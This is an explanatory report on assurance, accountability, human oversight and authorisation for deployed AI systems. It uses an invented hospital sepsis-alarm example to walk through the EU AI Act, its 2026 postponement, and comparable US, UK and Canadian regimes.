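# Assurance standards for deployed AI systems: accountable roles, intended use, validation, logging and post-deployment monitoring

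## What assurance means and which rules apply to AI in operation

AI assurance is the practice of showing, with evidence that someone else can check, that an AI system in use meets its requirements. The idea is much older than AI. Company auditors, aircraft inspectors and drug regulators all check the grounds for another party's statements before people rely on them. Over the past decade or so, governments, bank supervisors and standards bodies have written assurance rules that cover AI. These rules deal with who is responsible for a system, what people may use it for, what evidence must exist before launch, and what must be recorded and measured afterwards.

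"AI system" here means the whole product in use: the model, its input data, the software around it and the screen that shows the result. A good model can be part of a poor system, such as one where laboratory results arrive three hours late.

### A hospital buys a sepsis alarm

The example in this section is an invented hospital that buys a sepsis-warning model. The hospital is in no particular country, so the rules of several countries can apply to it. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It can kill within days, so doctors want to start treatment early. The model reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and raises an alert when it predicts sepsis. The hospital uses it to monitor 20 admissions a day, and 5% of those patients, or one a day, develop sepsis. The vendor claims 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

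The vendor's two measures answer different questions, one about the patients who have sepsis and one about those who don't:

- sensitivity = patients with sepsis who trigger an alert ÷ all patients with sepsis
- specificity = patients without sepsis who trigger no alert ÷ all patients without sepsis

Over ten days, 200 patients are admitted and 10 of them develop sepsis. The model catches 8 of these cases and misses 2. It also gives false alerts for 10% of the other 190 patients, which is 19 people. Staff therefore see 27 alerts, of which 8 (about 30%) are correct.

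If the vendor's claim is true, we should expect all of these results, including that seven alerts in ten are wrong. Patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

### A claim, the evidence for it, and someone able to check

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements, based on evidence another party can check.

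The claim has to be specific enough to be proved false. "Helps clinicians spot sepsis early" is too vague. "80% sensitivity" is better, but it leaves out which patients it covers and how many hours earlier the model detects sepsis than a doctor would. If the vendor counts an alert as a success even if it arrives after antibiotics have been started, the model could reach 80% without helping anyone.

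For the hospital, evidence would be a set of patient records that pairs the model's outputs with later diagnoses, along with an account of how the vendor chose the patients, rather than a slide that only repeats the 80% claim.

Then someone has to check the evidence, which takes access to it, the skill to read it, and enough independence to give an unwelcome answer. The checker might be the hospital's own statistician, a regulator, or what EU law calls a notified body. A notified body is an inspection organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess products. These checkers differ a lot in how much they can see and who pays them, so they can justify different degrees of confidence, and a certificate doesn't show how much confidence is justified.

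People often use "assurance" loosely to mean testing or risk management. Testing produces evidence. If the vendor ran its model over 50,000 old records, that was a test, and it becomes part of assurance when somebody connects the result to a claim about this hospital's patients and lets an outsider examine it. Risk management means deciding which harms matter and what to do about them. The hospital might decide that two missed cases in ten days are tolerable because nurses also do their own checks. Assurance would then have to establish that the number really is two and that the nurses really do the checks.

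Legal liability concerns who pays after something goes wrong. Lawyers will want to see the assurance evidence, but it does not settle the case. A court may hold a vendor liable despite extensive evidence, and a hospital with none may owe no damages until a patient is harmed.

### How tightly each kind of rule binds

The main frameworks use much the same vocabulary of risk, oversight and monitoring, so readers can easily miss whether a particular one is mandatory.

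Some rules for AI in operation are legally binding. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page explains. It bans some practices and sets its most extensive product requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or assists in robotic surgery. The Act distinguishes the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its work. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and authorities can order the product off the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces binding rules on medical devices, including software that qualifies as a device, and can also stop a manufacturer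 from selling.

Governments also issue directives to their own staff. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs how US federal agencies use AI, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making serves a similar purpose for Canadian federal departments. An agency that ignores such a directive is accountable to the centre of government, which may order it to switch the system off. These directives affect private companies only indirectly, through the terms of public contracts.

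Supervisory guidance is not legally binding. US bank regulators jointly publish guidance, currently SR 26-2, on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong. A bank can depart from it without breaking the law, but its supervisor can still act if the bank is run unsafely as a result. Most banks prefer not to test how far they can depart from the guidance before that happens.

Voluntary standards carry no legal penalty. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common method for finding and handling risks, but no certificate. A company that ignores both may lose a customer who wanted one of them, and may also find that a contract requires it to follow one.

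Harmonised standards are specific to Europe and are voluntary but have a legal effect. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one. If it approves the result, it adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to its account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. From then on, whoever follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The law firm CMS stresses that the presumption is rebuttable. Authorities can still ask questions, but the burden of proof has shifted in the company's favour.

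A provider can therefore ignore a harmonised standard without breaking any rule, but it then has to prove by its own means that it meets the law, which is slower and less certain. It may also lose a cheaper route to market, because some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allow this for a high-risk AI product only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all of the Act's technical requirements.

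In May 2024 the European Commission's AI Office judged that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the EU AI Act as adopted, as Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Following the standard, even with a certificate, therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

| Framework | Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
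| EU AI Act | Binding law | Providers and deployers of AI systems in the EU market | In force since August 2024; prohibitions apply; high-risk duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |
| FDA device rules | Binding law | Makers of medical devices for the US market, including device software | In force; revised quality-system regulation since February 2026 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Government directive | US federal agencies | In force since April 2025 |
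| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Government directive | Canadian federal departments | In force since April 2019 |
| US interagency bank model guidance (SR 26-2) | Supervisory guidance | No one strictly; supervisors expect banks to take account of it | Current; dates from 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Organisations that adopt it or accept it by contract | Published December 2023 |
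| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | No one | Version 1.0 published January 2023 |

### Why the European dates moved

The AI Act is the most detailed of these frameworks, but its central part, the duties for high-risk systems, does not yet apply. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

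In the preamble, the European Union's legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules. They argued that starting on time would have raised compliance costs without justification.

The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last revised in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and missed it again after the Commission extended it to August 2025.

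The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived only after the postponement. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect. The standard covers a provider's quality management, meaning its internal policies, roles and procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the bodies that wrote the standard, describes it as a practical framework for AI governance. The other standards were still in development in October 2026. A provider can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for its system's accuracy, data quality or log design.

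In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, signed an open letter urging the Commission to "stop the clock" on key parts of the Act for two years, a longer delay than industry eventually got. They complained that companies could not prepare for rules whose practical details were unfinished. After negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, some politicians sympathetic to that view wanted more. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that the European Parliament's centre-right EPP group welcomed a compromise that supports innovation, while the liberal Renew group was pleased but would have liked further simplification.

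Civil society groups mostly objected. EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, wrote in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that "delayed safeguards mean delayed accountability". It argued that the Commission should have supported the original timetable with guidance, money and timely standards, and that reopening a law before it applies teaches companies to treat implementation as a second round of lobbying. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) that companies using AI in hiring, credit scoring or insurance will not have to prove their systems safe until December 2027. BEUC counted the lost protection from August 2026, which was the original date for those uses, but the original date for medical devices was August 2027.

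Both sides are partly right. Companies could comply even while the standards were late, because standards are optional and a provider can demonstrate conformity without them. But companies had no cheap and predictable way to do so, which may have made compliance nearly impossible for a small vendor. The delay does not by itself produce the missing standards, and the new dates are fixed. If the standards bodies are late a third time, the duties will start without the standards unless legislators postpone them again.

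Private standards bodies write the harmonised standards, which come close to deciding what the law means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the delay means for the hospital

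If the hospital is in the EU, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Software that guides the treatment of a condition as dangerous as sepsis will generally count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, so the relevant date is 2 August 2028.

Until then, EU medical-device law still applies, and the vendor needs clinical evidence and a device certificate to sell to the hospital. Only the AI Act's additional duties, such as those on training data, automatic logs and human oversight, have to wait. Civil society groups, including Amnesty International, argued in an open letter that the proposed changes would undermine the Act's protections for high-risk medical systems. The final text keeps medical devices within the Act's high-risk regime and moves only machinery to its own sector's rules.

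The rules for existing products may matter more to this hospital than the deadline. High-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. Under the European Union's preamble, one unit lawfully sold or put into service before the deadline is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. If the vendor installs its first sepsis alarm in the EU in July 2028, it can sell an identical one to this hospital in 2031 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

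As an exception, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This may include publicly run hospitals, depending on how regulators and courts interpret "public authorities". Everyone else has an incentive to release a first unit early and then leave the design unchanged, even though the software ought to improve.

The vendor also cannot yet draw up a final list of its duties, because the Commission may limit AI Act requirements that overlap with device law where device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

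## Who answers for a deployed AI system

Suppose a patient at the hospital develops sepsis, the alarm doesn't sound and the patient dies. Investigators find that laboratory results had been reaching the model three hours late. A data engineer looks after the laboratory feed, the chief medical officer runs the sepsis programme, and the vendor built the model assuming that results arrive within an hour.

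The engineer is responsible for the task of keeping the feed running, while the chief medical officer is accountable for an outcome. If patients with sepsis go untreated, the officer has to explain this to the hospital's board and may lose the post, even though other people did the work. A court decides liability, which can mean punishment as well as damages.

Any of these forms of responsibility can exist without the others. The officer may have to resign without owing anyone money. The vendor may owe a great deal even if none of its staff was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even when they were not at fault. The engineer may be the first person blamed despite having followed the manual exactly.

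Assurance rules work mostly by making people accountable. A court case may come years after a death, but someone needs to collect evidence about a deployed system while it is in use. People are more likely to do that if they know they will have to answer for the result.

### What the AI Act requires of vendor and hospital

Article 16 of the AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system twelve duties, which EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the amended law. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, lists the deployer's duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, the main duties for the sepsis alarm fall to its provider and deployer as follows.

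| Matter | Vendor (provider) | Hospital (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the system | Meet the Act's technical requirements and complete the conformity assessment before sale | Use the system according to its instructions |
| Input data | Design the system for its intended data | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Human oversight | Build in the means for people to oversee the system | Assign competent people to do it |
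| Records | Keep the technical documentation, and any logs it controls | Keep any logs it controls |
| Danger in use | Correct the system and inform those affected | Suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority |
| Dealing with authorities | Demonstrate conformity on a reasoned request | Cooperate with their actions |

Responsibility is divided roughly according to what each party is able to do. For example, a hospital can't see how the vendor trained its model, and the vendor has no access to the laboratory where the hospital works.

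Responsibility for the late results does not fall clearly on either the vendor or the hospital. The hospital controls the feed, so it has the duty on input data. But it could argue that the results were representative of its patients, though old, and that it had followed the instructions for use. If those instructions never mentioned a time limit, much of the fault lies with the vendor, but if they did, the hospital has little defence.

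Some deployer duties depend on why a system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. A deployer that uses a listed system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, must in most cases also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. The sepsis alarm is high-risk because it is a medical device, so neither duty applies to it unless the vendor also intends it for emergency triage. At least under this Act, a loan applicant may therefore have a right to be told about the use of AI when a patient with suspected sepsis does not.

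### When the hospital becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without building anything. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. Suppose the hospital belongs to a chain that puts its own name on the alarm before installing it in all its clinics. The chain then takes on all the provider obligations in Article 16, including the conformity assessment and the quality management system, and the vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system.

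The rule applies "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so the chain could pay the vendor to keep doing the work. The wording is less clear about whether an authority could still fine the chain if the vendor did the work badly. A cautious chain would therefore leave the vendor's name on the screen.

The hospital would also become the provider if it made a substantial modification, for instance by retraining the model on its own records in a way the vendor had not foreseen in its assessment.

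Responsibility is harder to assign if the hospital starts using the alarm's risk scores to decide which patients get a bed in intensive care. Article 25's rule on changes of purpose does not apply, because it covers only systems that were not high-risk before the change, and the alarm already was. The hospital might still become the provider, because an unplanned change that alters the intended purpose counts as a substantial modification. But the hospital has not changed the software. If using the scores differently is not a change to the system, the hospital remains a deployer, and its breach is that it ignored the instructions for use.

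The rule on changes of purpose fits another case better. The hospital has a licence for a general-purpose chatbot, which doctors use to draft letters. One doctor writes a prompt that makes the chatbot read nursing notes and flag possible sepsis, and the ward adopts the prompt. If this new use makes the system high-risk, the hospital becomes its provider, even though it knows almost nothing about how the developer built or tested the chatbot.

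The 2026 amendments deal with that ignorance. The original provider already had to cooperate with the new one, and the amended article spells out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

These duties don't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer can do that with one sentence in its terms of use, and most seem to have little reason not to. The hospital would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them, so in practice it would have to drop the idea.

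This result is defensible, because a company that sells a letter-writing tool should not have to open its files to every customer who finds a dangerous use for it. But the amendments will therefore give the least help to organisations that repurpose general chatbots, which probably have the least information to begin with. The vendor of the rebranded alarm can hardly invoke the exception, because it sold the alarm as a high-risk system. Even there, the article leaves trade secrets protected, so the chain can expect arguments about how much documentation is "sufficient".

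Under the amended article, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. A small vendor that buys its language model from a very large company will want these terms, because the law requires an agreement but does not offset the supplier's greater bargaining power.

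Information about accidents may still not reach the companies that need it. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, pointed out that the Act does not oblige developers of ordinary general-purpose models, meaning those outside its systemic-risk category, to exchange serious-incident information with the companies that build on them. If the vendor had built its alarm on such a model, and the model had caused another customer's product to fail, the vendor might hear about the failure only if its contract required the developer to report it. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

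### Naming people inside the organisation

Articles 16 and 26 place their duties on organisations. A hospital could comply fully with Article 26 without deciding which executive answers for the sepsis alarm. The vendor must go a little further, because its quality management system must set out the responsibilities of management and staff. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft that became the harmonised standard EN 18286, has a clause on roles, responsibility and authorities for this purpose.

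Banks have more experience assigning responsibility for models. SR 11-7, the 2011 US supervisory guidance that shaped practice before SR 26-2, separates model ownership from validation. The owner is usually the business unit that uses the model, such as the credit card division, and it answers for the model's use and for getting it validated. Developers build the model, and a validator with no stake in the result then tests it. In small banks, only a few people may understand the model well enough to do any of these jobs, and fully separating the roles is expensive.

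Many large companies generalise this into the "three lines model" of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line provides the product or service and manages its risks. The second line, such as a risk or compliance department, sets expectations, advises and challenges. The third line, internal audit, reports independently to the governing body on whether the other two are doing their jobs. According to WBCSD and IIA's *Embedding ESG and sustainability considerations into the Three Lines Model*, the IIA's update of the model reduces governance to accountability, actions and assurance. At the hospital, the ward that uses the alarm would be in the first line, the patient-safety office in the second and the internal auditor in the third.

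Adding lines of defence does not necessarily make a system safer. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, warns firms to be careful about adding half-lines such as "1.5" or "1B", because these can dilute or fragment responsibility. For example, a ward manager who knows that three other offices are reviewing the alarm may reasonably think there is little left to check.

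UK financial regulation makes individuals responsible, not just departments. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a regulator approves each senior manager before they take up the post, and the firm records what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament first passed a version that required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but it dropped this requirement in 2016. The Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 *AI Update* explains that AI falls under these existing roles, so whoever is responsible for a business area is also responsible for the AI it uses.

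A case that did not involve AI shows how this can work for complicated technology. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and many customers then could not use their accounts. A sister company, SABIS, had built the platform with many subcontractors. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. The regulator held Abarca responsible for the part of the project he controlled, although he had not written the faulty software.

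### The four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies similar ideas to the companies that build the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and signatories use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models. However, according to the copy of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

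Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities. The Code also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough, with lighter rules for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute copy, and its main points follow.

| Responsibility | Work involved | Who holds it | Lighter rule for smaller companies |
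|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's risk processes | A board committee or an independent body | One board member may have primary responsibility |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | None |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk processes, including by doing risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products | An executive with this task; the text does not repeat the ban on running research or products |
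| Assurance | Telling the board whether the risk processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | The board assesses the processes itself from time to time |

The head of research thus owns the risks that the research creates. That person can change how the company trains the model, whereas a risk officer without that power could do little to reduce the risks. Because the head of research also wants the next model to succeed, this arrangement may look like a conflict of interest, so the Code assigns oversight to someone else.

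In smaller companies, the person who oversees the work may also be the person doing it. Company size here depends on staff and finances, not on how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with a few hundred researchers and little revenue could therefore qualify for the lighter rules while training a model that carries systemic risk.

The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, concentrates on the four responsibilities because they are the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. It interprets the text by its wording, legal context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist for companies. It also notes that each company must describe its allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages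 systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore compare this description with what the company does.

Commitment 8 also requires companies to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, since titles alone would achieve little. A monitoring team that has to wait for computing power until the research department has finished can't test a model before release. The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. However, the commitment does not give the monitoring executive a veto over a launch.

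### The nurse at the screen

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

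A leaked early draft of the EU AI Act would have protected overseers more. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), it let overseers decide against using a system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission's official proposal dropped the phrase and stressed the user organisation's discretion instead. It mentioned competence, training and authority only in the preamble. The final Act made all three binding, but Articles 14 and 26 contain no such protection for a nurse who wrongly overrides the alarm.

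People often miss a machine's errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms shown with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them an explanation of the model's prediction barely helped.

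Both were experiments, and doctors on a ward can examine the patient and ask a colleague. On the other hand, the radiologists saw wrong suggestions fairly often, and people who rarely see a system fail may well be less alert when it does.

The sepsis alarm adds a difficulty because its worst errors are failures to sound. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid would have missed, compared with 59% for those who had the aid.

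The hospital can estimate how much nurse time good oversight would take. In the ten-day example, the alarm raises 27 alerts and none for the other 173 patients, 2 of whom have sepsis. If a proper check takes a nurse ten minutes, checking every alert takes 4.5 hours. Finding the 2 missed cases means checking all 173 patients without alerts, which takes almost 29 hours. If nurses have time for that, the hospital hardly needs the alarm. Under a policy that "a nurse reviews the system's output", nurses will in practice check only the patients with alerts.

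This is why some researchers distrust human oversight as a safeguard. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where accounts of "human error" drew attention away from how the control systems had behaved.

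A 2018 accident in Arizona partly fits the description. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators blamed Vasquez's distraction by a phone, but they also criticised Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Vasquez had some control and could probably have braked in time if she had been watching the road. Elish's objection still applies to who bore the consequences, because Uber had set up a job that people are known to do badly.

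One response is to require government agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Ben Green proposes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people cannot do most of what the policies expect of them. The hospital could include some known wrong outputs in a trial on old cases and count how many the nurses catch. Article 26(2) does not require such a trial.

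### How Britain divides up the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the problem of the blameworthy bystander by changing who is answerable for the driving. It sets out three roles.

The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, puts the vehicle forward for authorisation and answers for how it drives itself. The company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies safety information. A licensed operator runs journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, as with a driverless taxi, and must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The user-in-charge is a person who sits where they could drive but is not driving. While the vehicle drives itself, that person is not legally answerable for speeding or running a red light.

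The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as having insurance, and must take back control when the car issues a "transition demand". Once the time allowed for the handover runs out, that person is legally the driver again. The handover is the weak point, given how people behave around automation, so the Act requires the car to give enough warning and be able to cope safely if nobody responds.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait for fault to be settled. The government aims to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well its division of responsibility works after a serious crash.

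Nurses have no comparable immunity. One reason is that a self-driving car is either driving itself or not, but a nurse keeps caring for the patient while using a sepsis alarm, so it would be hard to identify the moment when the alarm had taken over.

### Can anyone fairly answer for the work of many hands?

A more basic objection holds that naming an accountable person is unfair however carefully one does it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials: when many people contribute to a decision, it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Neither concluded that nobody should answer, but others can use the problem to argue just that:

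1. It is fair to make someone answer for a harm only if they could control its causes and could have foreseen it.
2. Harm from an AI system usually results from several people's contributions in combination.
3. None of those people controlled or could have foreseen the combination.
4. So it is not fair to make any of them answer for the harm.

The sepsis death seems to fit. The vendor made a normal assumption about laboratory results, the engineer kept the feed running as specified, and the nurse trusted a system that the hospital had told staff to trust.

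The second premise is largely true. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) observes that a single accountability framework is hard to design because every AI system has a different supply chain, whose members have different but overlapping obligations.

The first premise is plausible for blame and much less so for accountability. A person who accepts a senior post, with its pay and powers, also accepts having to explain what happens there. Asking the chief medical officer for an explanation is not an accusation. Punishment requires more, and the premise is partly right here. Under the UK regime for senior managers, the regulator asks whether they took reasonable steps. It applied this test in the TSB case and did not need to show that Abarca could have foreseen each fault in the platform. Compensation may require less, since a car insurer pays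 without having done anything wrong. Nissenbaum likewise urged people to keep accountability separate from liability to compensate.

The third premise confuses controlling every cause of the death, which nobody did, with being able to prevent it, which several people were. The hospital could have run the alarm on its live laboratory feed for a week and compared the timestamps. The vendor could have programmed the system to show a warning when results were old. They could have foreseen the combination of causes just by looking, and whether anyone looks depends largely on whether it is someone's job.

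In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gave the premise stronger support by arguing that when a machine keeps learning in use, even its maker cannot predict what it will do and so lacks the control that responsibility requires. The sepsis model does not learn on the ward, but a vendor could sell one that does. The usual reply is that someone still chose to put an unpredictable system in charge of something important, and can answer for that choice. This seems right up to a point. It makes the vendor answerable for taking that risk, though perhaps not for each resulting failure.

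*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties along the supply chain using four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Benefit and capability can justify giving a duty even to someone who did not cause the problem. The vendor earns money from every alarm it sells and has the engineers to add a warning about old data. Both are reasons to give it that job, regardless of who caused this failure.

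The argument still has some force where people lack control. If the hospital had built its own sepsis tool on a chatbot whose developer had opted out of cooperating, nobody at the hospital could have found out why it failed. An executive can also lack control. A chief medical officer who answers for the alarm needs a contractual right to the vendor's test results, the power to switch the alarm off, and a budget for trials like the one with the timestamps. Without these, the officer is in much the same position as Elish's operators, who were blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

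## Who may authorise a system to operate

Authorisation is a formal decision, by someone with the power to make it, that a system may operate under stated conditions. Whoever makes the decision accepts the remaining risk. Someone must authorise the hospital's use of the sepsis alarm before the chief medical officer can be accountable for it.

At the sensitivity the vendor claims, the alarm will miss about 73 of the hospital's 365 sepsis cases a year. The person who authorises it accepts that nurses won't catch all of these, perhaps on condition that laboratory results reach the model within an hour and that the authorisation expires after a year.

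The person who authorised a system is often also accountable for it, but these can be different people. For example, a new chief medical officer who inherits the alarm is accountable for it without having authorised it.

A finding of conformity establishes only that a product meets certain requirements. A notified body can correctly find that the alarm conforms to EU device law without knowing that this hospital's laboratory is slow. The hospital can accept that finding and still refuse to switch the alarm on.

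Software engineers also use "authorisation" more narrowly to mean permission to perform a particular action, such as opening a patient's record. The alarm may have permission to run on every ward but not to order antibiotics. The difference matters when police use live facial recognition in public places. Where national law allows this, the AI Act normally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use in advance, however carefully the system has been assessed.

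### Five answers to the same question

The table compares how five regimes decide whether a system may operate. SP 800-37 is the NIST manual that US federal agencies follow when they authorise computer systems.

| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | How long it lasts | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 43 | The provider, in some cases with a notified body's certificate | Technical documentation and quality management system | Declaration: no fixed end. Certificate: at most four or five years | The notified body (certificate); market authorities (the product) |
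| NIST SP 800-37 | A senior "authorising official" | Security and privacy plans, an assessor's report, a list of unfixed weaknesses | Until a set date, or indefinitely under continuous monitoring | The authorising official |
| Canada's directive | Depends on impact, up to a committee of ministers | A scored questionnaire and, for higher impacts, peer review | No fixed end, but departments must keep the questionnaire up to date | No special procedure |
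| OMB M-25-21 | The official who signs for the risk | Tests, an impact assessment and an internal review | No fixed end; waivers need yearly certification | The agency, which must stop non-compliant uses |
| OpenAI's release reviews | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Test results and written safety arguments | Until the model moves to its next stage | Leadership or the committee |

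### In Europe the maker usually decides

Under the AI Act, providers can sell most high-risk systems without an official's authorisation. For nearly all the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. It verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and may start selling. Outsiders read the documentation only if an authority asks for it. The legislators limited outside assessment partly because they doubted that certifiers had enough experience with such systems.

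Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception in Annex III. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for the Act's technical requirements. The delay in writing these standards therefore increases outside scrutiny. EN 18286, the only harmonised standard in October 2026, does not cover the technical requirements, so a provider of facial recognition would have needed a notified body if the duties had already applied.

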